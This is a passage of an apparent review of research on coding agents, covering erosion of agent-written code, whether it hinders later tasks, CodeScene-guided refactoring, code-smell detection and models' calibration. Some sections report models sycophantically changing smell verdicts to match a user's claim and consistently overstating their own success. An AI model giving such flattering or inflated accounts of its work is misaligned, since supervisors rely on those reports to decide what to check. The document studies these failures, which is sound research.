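| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
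| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

The best score is only 1.5 points above GPT-5.5's, and all of these models have higher erosion than the average human project. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had less erosion at the higher effort setting, which cost about three and four times as much, respectively. They may have spent some of the extra effort on structure, but differences in erosion between newer models could also reflect the prompt instead of the model or the effort setting. The leaderboard includes runs with different prompts and doesn't label them. GPT-5.4, for example, has three entries that match its results with the three prompts above.

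GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at the higher setting is 0.16, slightly below the human average. This may be a real improvement, but Snorkel AI lists many more wasteful patterns than the paper does, so the two figures may not be comparable. The leaderboard also gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code gets worse more slowly as a program grows.

### Whether eroded code makes later work harder

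A worse score on these metrics matters only if it means the program is harder to change. In SlopCodeBench, agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of last ones. Agents may have done worse because the code had become harder to change, or because the later requirements were harder.

Erosion predicted very little about the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.02 with the pass rate and 0.17 with the cost, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. The prompt experiment also suggests that erosion matters little to later success, since the anti-slop prompt cut erosion sharply without helping agents solve more checkpoints. But the prompt may also have drawn the agents' attention away from correctness, which could have hidden a benefit of lower erosion.

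To separate the effect of the code from the difficulty of the task, researchers need to give an agent the same task on two versions of the same program. Two research groups have done this and got different results.

### CodeThread

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, developed a method called CodeThread, which turns a task from an existing benchmark into a two-part experiment:

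1. The researchers take a task, such as fixing a reported bug in an open-source project, and find the functions it involves.
2. They delete the contents of those functions, keeping only the names and inputs.
3. An agent rewrites the functions from a description generated by a language model.
4. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and has not already completed the benchmark task.
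5. The agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once on its own version and once on the human original.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, with tasks from four benchmarks. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when agents built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
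|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, though some of the differences involve very few tasks. Only 16 FeatBench tasks passed the filter for all four models, so a change of 6.2 points there is a single task. The combined results for all 406 shared tasks are more reliable. GLM 4.7's success rate was 9.6 points lower on agent code, Claude's and MiniMax's were each 6.2 points lower, and GPT-5's was the same.

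The average drop was largest when the later task was a refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. This is consistent with agent code being harder to reorganise, but there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code.

The researchers ran each model once on each version of a task. Because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, chance could explain many of the individual differences, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. In 64.3% of the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one version, that version was the human one. Chance alone would have produced a roughly even split.

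Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that would predict which version led to success. They measured the agent's rewritten functions by number of lines, a measure based on counting symbols, cyclomatic complexity, and a related measure that penalises nesting, but none of these predicted the outcome. The only useful predictor was the number of lines added for the later task. When agents wrote more code on top of the agent version than on top of the human one, they were more likely to succeed only on the human version.

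A better clue was whether the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human original. When only one version led to success on the later task, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high if the two differed in this way. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code substitutes an empty value and continues. The existing tests pass either way, but the later task may depend on the error.

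The agent has changed what the function does, which would be a mistake in refactoring. CodeThread's results may therefore partly reflect small changes in behaviour that the tests missed, rather than poor structure. But this explains only some of the failures. The researchers asked another language model to examine 262 cases in which the agent's version behaved differently and only the human version led to success. The model attributed the failure to the difference in behaviour in 20.6% of these cases and judged the two unrelated in 74.4%.

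### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sequences of three tasks. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 such sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempt the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from their own. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

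Both attempts at the first task start from identical code, so any difference in their success rates should be due to chance. That difference was only 1.8 points. On the later tasks, agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

Pan and colleagues also counted how often agents completed the new task and passed all the earlier tasks' tests. Agents did so in 33.6% of attempts when building on the developers' code, but in only 19.6% when building on their own code. To find out why, the researchers separated cases where the agent's code already failed earlier tests from cases where it passed them all.

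| Agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Fully successful on developers' code | Fully successful on agent's code | Change on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Nearly all the damage came from inherited failures. In 28% of those cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next attempt started without a feature it might need. In most of the others, the code existed but gave wrong results or lacked something the tests required.

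Agents almost never repaired these failures. They couldn't see the failing tests, so they had to spot the faults by reading the code, and sometimes they copied the faults instead. For example, Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function to `python_unidiff`, a library that reads lists of changes to code. The function was supposed to read such a list from text, but the agent split the text into lines in a way that removed the line endings, which broke the result. The next task was to add the same ability to another part of the library. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it reused the faulty splitting and failed again.

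When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. The researchers excluded a few cases in which the new task was already complete or they could not check it. In the remaining 619, full success was 2.7 points more common on the agent's code (margin of error −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain. But on the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (−3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible.

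### Why the two studies disagree

CodeThread also used agent code only if it passed the existing tests, and three of its four models still did worse when building on that code, so the filter alone can't explain SWE-Maintain's result. Several explanations are plausible, but nobody has run both experiments with the same models.

The tasks in SWE-Maintain are smaller than those in SWE-Bench Pro, where CodeThread found its largest drop. The developers' solution in SWE-Maintain typically changes one file and 17 lines, while solutions in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 5.2 files. Structure probably matters less when a change is small. In CodeThread, the agent has also just rewritten functions that the next task involves, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain are unrelated to the earlier ones. Poor structure in one part of a program may not affect work on another.

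SWE-Maintain's comparison also over-represents easier sequences, because an agent's code can pass the earlier tests only if the agent solved the earlier tasks, and agents solve easy tasks more often. The table above shows the effect, since agents were more than twice as successful in these cases even when they started from the developers' code. If structure matters most in difficult projects, the comparison leaves out many of the relevant cases. Newer models may also be better at working with agent code. GPT-5 showed no overall gap in CodeThread, and the models in SWE-Maintain are more recent than any that Patel and colleagues tested.

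Pan and colleagues found some signs that structure matters. In cases where the agent had failed when it started from the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed on its own code if its earlier change had been less complex than the developers'. It was also more likely to succeed, and used fewer tokens, if its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. None of the properties they measured predicted when the agent's code would cause a failure, but they had only 36 such failures to analyse.

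An agent's code can also pass its tests and fail later. In `parse_crontab`, a library for scheduling rules, the agent had to make the code work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history also used `xrange`, and the agent's version crashed. The agent's fix was too narrow, but the crash also depended on new code written for the developer's version.

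Based on their results, Pan and colleagues advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every change, and say that protecting later maintenance doesn't require reviewing agent code for style or structure. The advice on rerunning tests has good support, since broken earlier requirements also accounted for many of the failures in SlopCodeBench. But the claim about review goes further than the evidence, which covers sequences of only three small changes, whereas `main` in Opus 4.7's version of `forge` grew over eight checkpoints. No one in these studies refactored an agent's code and measured whether the next task became easier. They also tested only how agents, not people, build on agent code. Patel and colleagues considered asking developers to do so but would have needed too many of them, so it remains unclear how much a function like that `main` would slow down a person.

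## Agents' own judgement compared with static analysis

In SlopCodeBench, naming specific faults in the prompt improved agents' code more than asking for refactoring in general. A static analysis tool can be even more specific, because it lists the faults in a particular file and their locations. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) measured how much this helps by having the same agent refactor each of 24,620 programs twice, once on its own judgement and once with reports from CodeScene, a commercial static analysis tool.

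### How the experiment worked

CodeScene looks for code smells and combines their number and severity into a score called Code Health, which runs from 1 (worst) to 10. A file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy. By default, CodeScene flags a function if it has at least 70 lines, a cyclomatic complexity of at least 9, control structures nested four deep, or more than four arguments. The ten-line `shipping_cost` function, with a complexity of 5, falls well below these limits, so CodeScene would probably not flag it for doing two jobs.

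The programs were single-file solutions to programming contest problems, with 9,825 in C++, 9,795 in Java and 5,000 in Python. The agent was gptme, an open-source tool, running Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

In both conditions, the prompt told the agent to improve maintainability without changing what the program did. The unguided agent read the file, decided what was wrong, rewrote the code and read it again, repeating this until it found no more problems. The guided agent followed the same loop but used CodeScene's review to find problems and check the result. Both agents decided when to stop, and neither could see the tests.

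The researchers called a refactoring effective if the program compiled, passed all its tests and had a higher Code Health score than before.

| Language | Agent | Passed all tests | Higher Code Health | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | Unguided | 62.1% | 30.6% | 17.6% |
| | Guided | 59.8% | 69.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | Unguided | 77.2% | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| | Guided | 68.6% | 81.8% | 54.8% |
| Python | Unguided | 82.4% | 43.0% | 34.4% |
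| | Guided | 78.7% | 77.2% | 60.3% |

The agent improved the score of fewer than half the programs when it worked without CodeScene's reports, although it had instructions to continue until no problems remained. The share of effective refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points when the agent had the reports, but it also broke more programs. Even in its best result with the reports, about four in ten attempts were ineffective.

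### From renaming to restructuring

The two agents also made different kinds of edit. The researchers used RefactoringMiner, a program that identifies refactorings in Java and Python, to compare the old and new code. Renaming variables made up 41% of the unguided agent's refactorings in Java and 57% in Python, which resembles the pattern Horikawa and colleagues found in public projects. Extract Method made up only 6% and 5%. For the guided agent, Extract Method made up 45% in Java and 24% in Python.

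The guided agent made fewer than half as many refactorings in Java overall, but about three times as many method extractions (roughly 34,900 compared with 11,100). These extractions removed many long and complicated functions but created other code smells.

| Smell | Original code | After unguided refactoring | After guided refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function too long | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Function too complex | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
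| Deep nesting | 5,635 | 4,883 | 2,410 |
| Too many arguments | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Too many basic values passed between functions | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |

The new smells are a side effect of extracting functions. If a block of code uses six local variables, the agent has to pass all six to the new function unless it first groups them into an object, which it seldom did. CodeScene also reports these smells, so the guided agent could have found them at its next check, but it often left them in place.

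The unguided agent created the same smells in smaller numbers. In C++ it also increased deep nesting, from 5,670 cases before refactoring to 6,357 after.

### Where guidance made results worse

Guidance helped most when a program was already in fairly good condition. The researchers modelled how the odds of an effective refactoring depended on the program's starting score, with and without guidance. For C++, the guided agent's advantage, measured in log-odds, comes to:

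advantage = −2.229 + 0.455 × starting Code Health

A positive result means the guided agent was more likely to succeed. The advantage is zero at a score of 4.9, and the unguided agent did better below that. The same calculation gives a break-even score of 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. For a C++ program with a starting score of 9, the model predicts a gain of 34 percentage points from guidance.

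On poor code, the guided agent usually still raised the score, but it broke the program more often. When it succeeded, the improvement was larger. Among C++ programs below the break-even score that still passed their tests, the median gain was 3.29 points with guidance and 1.25 without.

The break-even scores are rough estimates because few programs were in poor condition. Only 479 C++, 237 Java and 10 Python programs started with a score below 6. Technical faults also counted against the guided agent. The software connecting it to CodeScene crashed in 674 runs. In C++, it crashed in 13.1% of runs on programs that scored below 7, compared with 3.3% on the rest.

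### Failures, stopping and cost

Those crashes may explain the whole drop in the C++ pass rate, since there were 575 of them in C++ and the guided agent had only 228 more failures than the unguided one. They can't explain the drop in Java, where the guided agent had 841 more failures and only 92 crashes.

The guided agent's mistakes were often harder to notice. The share of attempts that produced a program that ran but gave wrong answers rose from 15.2% to 20.0% in C++, from 12.6% to 19.1% in Java and from 12.1% to 15.5% in Python. Over the same C++ programs, crashes fell from 887 to 370. Reorganising a function's logic can change its result without causing a visible error.

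The agent could have caught some failures itself by compiling or running its code, but the prompts didn't ask it to. The researchers read seven of its sessions, and it tried to run the program in only one.

Some of these sessions also show how the guided agent decided to stop. In one, it made several rewrites of a file that already scored 9.68. None improved the file, and the agent concluded that the remaining code smell was part of the problem the program was solving. In another, it tried three times to simplify a search function, then decided that separating its two parts would mean changing the algorithm. Both decisions sound reasonable, but seven sessions are too few to show how often the agent stopped at a sensible point.

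Agents with guidance used between 3.0 and 5.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as agents without it, and took about twice as many steps. Because more of their attempts succeeded, the number of tokens used per effective refactoring rose by less, to between 1.7 and 3.2 times the unguided number.

### What the design leaves standing

Part of the gain comes from how the researchers measured success. The guided agent could see the smells that determined its score, while the unguided agent had only a general instruction to improve maintainability. Renaming `a` to `total` may help a reader, especially in hastily written contest code, but it doesn't raise the Code Health score. The shift from renaming to extraction is firmer evidence, because the researchers measured it with RefactoringMiner, which doesn't use CodeScene's score.

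The researchers can't tell which part of the guidance mattered. The guided agent had a list of code smells, a score and a way to check each rewrite, and any outside feedback might have helped. Its prompt also allowed only changes "strictly necessary" to fix the problems identified, which may have discouraged renaming.

Markus Borg, one of the three authors, works for CodeScene. The researchers disclose this and have published their data. But the studies they cite as evidence that Code Health predicts defects and development time also involve CodeScene staff, so independent confirmation would be useful.

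A stronger model may need less guidance. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) used the same Python programs and definition of success, but gave models no CodeScene reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 effectively refactored 59.7% of a sample of 1,000 programs, almost matching the guided Qwen agent's 60.3% on the full set.

Claude Code, running the same Sonnet 4.5 on the same sample, reached only 22.0%. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and it broke 4.5% of the programs, compared with 14.6% when Sonnet 4.5 ran without the agent software. Borg and colleagues suspect that Anthropic deliberately made Claude Code cautious. They also gave it up to 400 files at a time and didn't let it run commands, which may have encouraged shallow edits. A model's unguided refactoring therefore depends heavily on the software and instructions around it, and can understate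 what the model can do.

The experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues shows that an agent can make structural changes it would not have chosen unprompted, but not that current agents need a static analysis tool or that the resulting code is easier to maintain. Contest programs are a poor test of maintainability because programmers rarely need to change them later and each one fits in a single file.

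SonarQube, another static analysis tool, can supply the same kind of guidance. *SmellCC* (Zhang, 2026) describes an editor extension that sends SonarQube's reports to a language model. In Zhang's own evaluation, the extension removed 96.8% of code smells with 91.3% accuracy, but it handles only the ten most common smells in Python.

### Whether cleaner code is easier to refactor safely

Borg and colleagues mainly tested whether models break healthy code less often than unhealthy code when refactoring. They asked each of five medium-sized models to refactor the same 5,000 Python programs, half of them healthy. All five broke healthy programs less often. Qwen3-Coder-30B broke 19.3% of the healthy programs and 27.8% of the unhealthy ones, while Gemma 3 27B broke 44.3% and 59.4%.

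The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested them on only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Healthy programs also have less to fix. Qwen left the score unchanged in 46% of its successful refactorings of healthy programs, compared with 32% for the others, so it may have broken fewer healthy programs partly because it changed less. Even combined with two other measures, Code Health was only slightly better than chance at predicting which refactorings would fail.

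Borg and colleagues recommend introducing AI tools on healthy code first and supervising them more closely on less healthy code. That seems sensible for weaker models, but it implies these models are least reliable on the code that most needs refactoring.

### How well models detect smells

Both experiments treat CodeScene's list of smells as correct. Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Strict Rules*, instead compared models with human opinion. They asked 76 people to rate 268 possible smells of nine kinds, taken from 30 Java projects, from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). At least two people rated each case, and a case counted as a smell if its average rating was above 3. The raters, whom the paper calls developers, were final-year computer science students, and fewer than half had a year or more of professional experience.

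The researchers then tested GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They told each model which smell to look for, gave it four questions based on published definitions, and showed it the relevant class. They also ran two static analysis tools for each smell.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that the raters considered smells, and recall is the share of the raters' smells that the model found. F1 combines them:

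F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The precision and recall labels in the paper's main results table appear to be swapped, because every figure labelled precision is a fraction of the number of true smells. The table below corrects this, and its last column shows the F1 score for flagging every case.

| Smell | Confirmed by raters | Best model: precision / recall | Best model F1 | Best tool F1 | Flag everything F1 |
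|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Class | 20 of 30 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Long Method | 25 of 30 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Data Class (stores data but does little with it) | 17 of 29 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Intensive Coupling (a method relies heavily on a few other classes) | 19 of 30 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Dispersed Coupling (a method relies on many other classes) | 18 of 30 | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
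| Feature Envy (a method uses other classes' data more than its own) | 16 of 29 | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Long Parameter List | 16 of 30 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery (one change requires small edits in many places) | 16 of 30 | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest (a subclass ignores most of what it inherits) | 10 of 30 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

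The best tool's score for Large Class also differs from the paper's, which doesn't match the tool's precision and recall.

The best model beat the best static tool on five of the nine smells. But no single model was best on all nine, and a poorly chosen model could miss most or all cases of a smell. Llama 3.3 found 15 of the 16 cases of Feature Envy, while GPT-5 mini found one. Qwen2.5-Coder found no cases of Shotgun Surgery.

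Even the best results are less impressive than they look, because the raters confirmed 59% of the cases, and flagging every case would have matched or beaten the best model on six of the nine smells. Llama 3.3 scored well on Large Class but flagged 4 of the 10 classes that the raters cleared. In ordinary projects, where smells are much rarer, even a lower rate of false alarms could produce more wrong warnings than right ones. All four models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

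Souza and colleagues also combined the six detectors (four models and two tools), counting a smell if at least three flagged it. This vote had a higher F1 score than the best single detector for Dispersed Coupling, Large Class and Long Method, an equal score for two other smells and a lower score for four. Souza and colleagues report that the vote had the best recall on seven smells, but with the labels corrected it led on only four and tied on one. They chose the three-vote threshold after comparing several thresholds against the raters' answers, which probably inflates the vote's scores.

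### Context and disagreement

Some smells depend on information that neither the models nor the static tools had. Whether code has Shotgun Surgery depends on which changes the team makes. A static tool can count the links between classes but can't determine which classes will need to change together, and the models received only one class. Refused Bequest depends partly on whether the rest of the program needs to treat the subclass like its parent.

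In Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, the raters and static tools flagged a class for processing lines of output as wrongly inheriting from Java's general output class. None of the models flagged it. Souza and colleagues suggest that this was because the class still did what an output class should do, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the inheritance.

People and tools set different limits on the number of parameters, even though a long parameter list should be easier to judge. The raters and static tools flagged methods with four parameters in fastjson, a Java library, but none of the models did. CodeScene's default limit would also have allowed these methods.

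People also disagree with the tools and with each other. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) describes an earlier study in which two people checked a sample of issues that static analysis reported. They agreed that only 62.7% were real issues. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence that people seldom agree about smells, but the two checkers gave the same verdict 91% of the time, so most of the disagreement was with the tools. The earlier study left out structural and naming problems, where opinions may differ more. In the study by Souza and colleagues, ratings of 2 and 5 would average 3.5 and count as a smell, even though the rater who gave the 2 thought the code was probably fine.

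A model's judgement of code can also depend on what the user says about it. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) gave two models the same code with different prompts. When a prompt claimed that the code was clean, or that a static analysis tool had found nothing wrong, the models changed up to 72% of their answers. These prompts also told the models to answer that there was no code smell, so some of the changes may only show that the models followed instructions. Asking the models to list evidence from the code first, and to treat the user's claim as unverified, reduced the changes to as little as 12%. Someone who wants an agent's independent opinion should therefore ask for it before giving their own.

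## How accurately models predict and report their own success at coding

Asking an agent for its opinion before giving one's own helps only if the agent's opinion is reliable. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking models about their own success, because tests can show whether the models were right. A supervisor could use a model's forecast of whether it will complete a task to decide whether to delegate it. Once the code is finished, the model's stated confidence in it could help the supervisor choose which changes to read closely, and its report of what it did, such as which instructions it followed, could help them choose what to check.

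### Measuring overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It should solve about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. The simplest measure of error is:

overconfidence = average predicted success − actual success rate

Suppose a model gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance and solves five. Its overconfidence is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points.

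That figure doesn't show how well the model's forecasts separate the tasks it will solve from the ones it will fail. Researchers measure this separately, as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares three imaginary models that each solve five of ten tasks.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Separation of successes from failures |
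|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the five it solves, 70% for the rest | 30 points | 0.40 | 1 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group forecasts with similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The model that forecasts 90% or 70% has the highest calibration error, but it is also the most useful, because a supervisor who noticed the pattern could give it only the tasks it rates at 90%.

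### Forecasts before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

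Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each increase in general ability, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Claude models seemed to be improving at this, although most of them did worse than several Llama and GPT models. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a more capable model predicts its own success more accurately.

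Nobody gave developers the same tasks, so it is also unclear whether people would do better. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted their own accuracy on tasks involving trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations about as well as people did, or better.

### Whether failure improves later decisions

A forecast matters most when the model can decline a task. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, a model earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. It got nothing for declining. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. On average, a model that accepted all nine contracts would earn nothing, while a model with perfect forecasts would earn $4.50. Models could see earlier contracts and their results, so they could learn from their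 failures. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

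The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, and every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after failing about half the time. The researchers found that all the models chose roughly as a rational decision-maker would if these predictions were accurate, so the poor decisions came from the predictions.

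Coding agents often have no such record, and those in SlopCodeBench had none. Showing an agent its past failures might make some models more cautious, but these results give little reason to expect it would help them identify the risky tasks.

### Confidence during a longer task

An agent learns more about a task as it reads the code and tries things, so its forecasts should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents resolve reported issues in real projects. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command) per task. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and once more after submitting its work.

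All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Just four of the ten models gave final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first step.

The Sonnet models' estimates of their own success became more accurate and then less accurate as they worked on a task. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which made the two easier to tell apart. But it kept rising on the tasks they would fail, until their estimates were less informative than at the start. Several of these models recovered some accuracy when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted answer. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

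Growing confidence late in a task was weak evidence that these models' work was going well. A supervisor might learn more from how quickly confidence rose, or from asking for a fresh assessment at the end, but the researchers did not test either method for supervising agents.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

People with little skill at something often overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models for this effect with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o. Overconfidence was also higher in languages where models did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, than in Python or JavaScript.

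But this pattern can appear just because a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy varies. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence, and gets 75% of Python questions and 40% of COBOL questions right. It is then overconfident by 5 percentage points in Python and 40 in COBOL. The researchers accept that the effect may be purely statistical.

The researchers' correlations don't settle the matter either. They are based on the difference between two measures of confidence, calculated by subtracting a measure of which of two questions the model felt surer about from the score it gave each answer. This difference grew as performance rose (correlation 0.775), which the researchers interpret as better models overestimating themselves more. That interpretation contradicts their main claim. A smaller check on code generation in eight languages appears to have the same problem.

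If a model's confidence doesn't fall when it writes in an unfamiliar language, a confidence threshold that works for Python will let through more bad code in COBOL.

### Confidence in finished code

Besides asking a model how confident it is, researchers can average the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it chose. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested whether signals like this average reveal faulty programs. They used three sets of Python tasks and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models never ran their code, and the researchers tested it afterwards to see which programs worked.

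Models usually assigned about the same average token probability to failing programs as to working ones. On two of the three task sets, it was typically above 0.90 for both. On the third, BigCodeBench, it was higher for CodeLlama's failures (0.956) than for its successes (0.943). None of the 17 signals calculated from the generated code scored above 0.70 at separating failures from successes.

They then checked what would happen if a team accepted only the 10% of programs with the highest average token probability.

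| Model | Tasks | All programs that passed | Passed among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | MBPP+ (introductory problems) | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder | MBPP+ | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama | BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| QwenCoder | BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

The filter helped CodeLlama on easy problems but removed every correct program on harder ones, so a team would have to test such a filter on its own code before relying on it.

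Telling the models not to answer when unsure didn't work reliably either. In one test, the prompt told OpenCoder to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but OpenCoder wrote a program that checked whether it is the sum of two squares. The researchers say the other models behaved similarly but give no counts.

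*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) also found that models' stated confidence was too high. In February 2026, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks that invite security mistakes. In a separate request, each model then estimated the chance that its program was secure. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged about 60%, but only 12% to 15% of its programs were secure. Of its programs, 33.9% were insecure despite an estimate of at least 80%. The figure was 17.5% for Gemini and 38.3% for Qwen.

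The prompt asked how likely the code was to be secure, assuming that it passed its functional tests, which check whether it does its job. But the researchers counted any program that failed those tests as insecure, so a model could answer the question correctly and still look overconfident.

When the researchers asked models directly whether the code would work, calibration error was even higher, at 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini and about 0.77 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that models can recognise many security flaws from the code itself, whereas a program may fail because of a missing import or a setting that the model can't see. The result on whether code works is more relevant to refactoring, because refactored code must first of all work as it did before.

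Siddiq and colleagues also had the models write patches for known vulnerabilities in existing projects. Calibration error was at least 0.60 for all three models. Many patches did not build, but even among those that did, the error was about 0.5. These tasks differ from the short ones in more than project size, but the results suggest that models are less well calibrated in ordinary development work than on small, self-contained programs.

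### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses a model's past results to correct its forecasts. For example, if tasks that the model gives an 80% chance of success succeed half the time, software can replace 80% with 50%. This corrects the average, but if the model gives every task the same forecast, the corrected forecasts still don't show which tasks will fail.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured forecasts of whether a program would pass with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. On BigCodeBench, recalibration cut CodeLlama's score from 0.856 to 0.061. But CodeLlama passes 6.5% of these tasks, and giving every program a 6.5% chance would also score about 0.061, so the recalibrated forecasts added almost no information beyond the pass rate.

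A better confidence signal can make recalibration more useful. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, argue that averaging token probabilities hides the important information when a model edits existing code. Most tokens in a small fix are easy to predict, but one wrong token, such as `<` instead of `<=`, can ruin it. They therefore tried using the probability of the least certain token as the measure of confidence.

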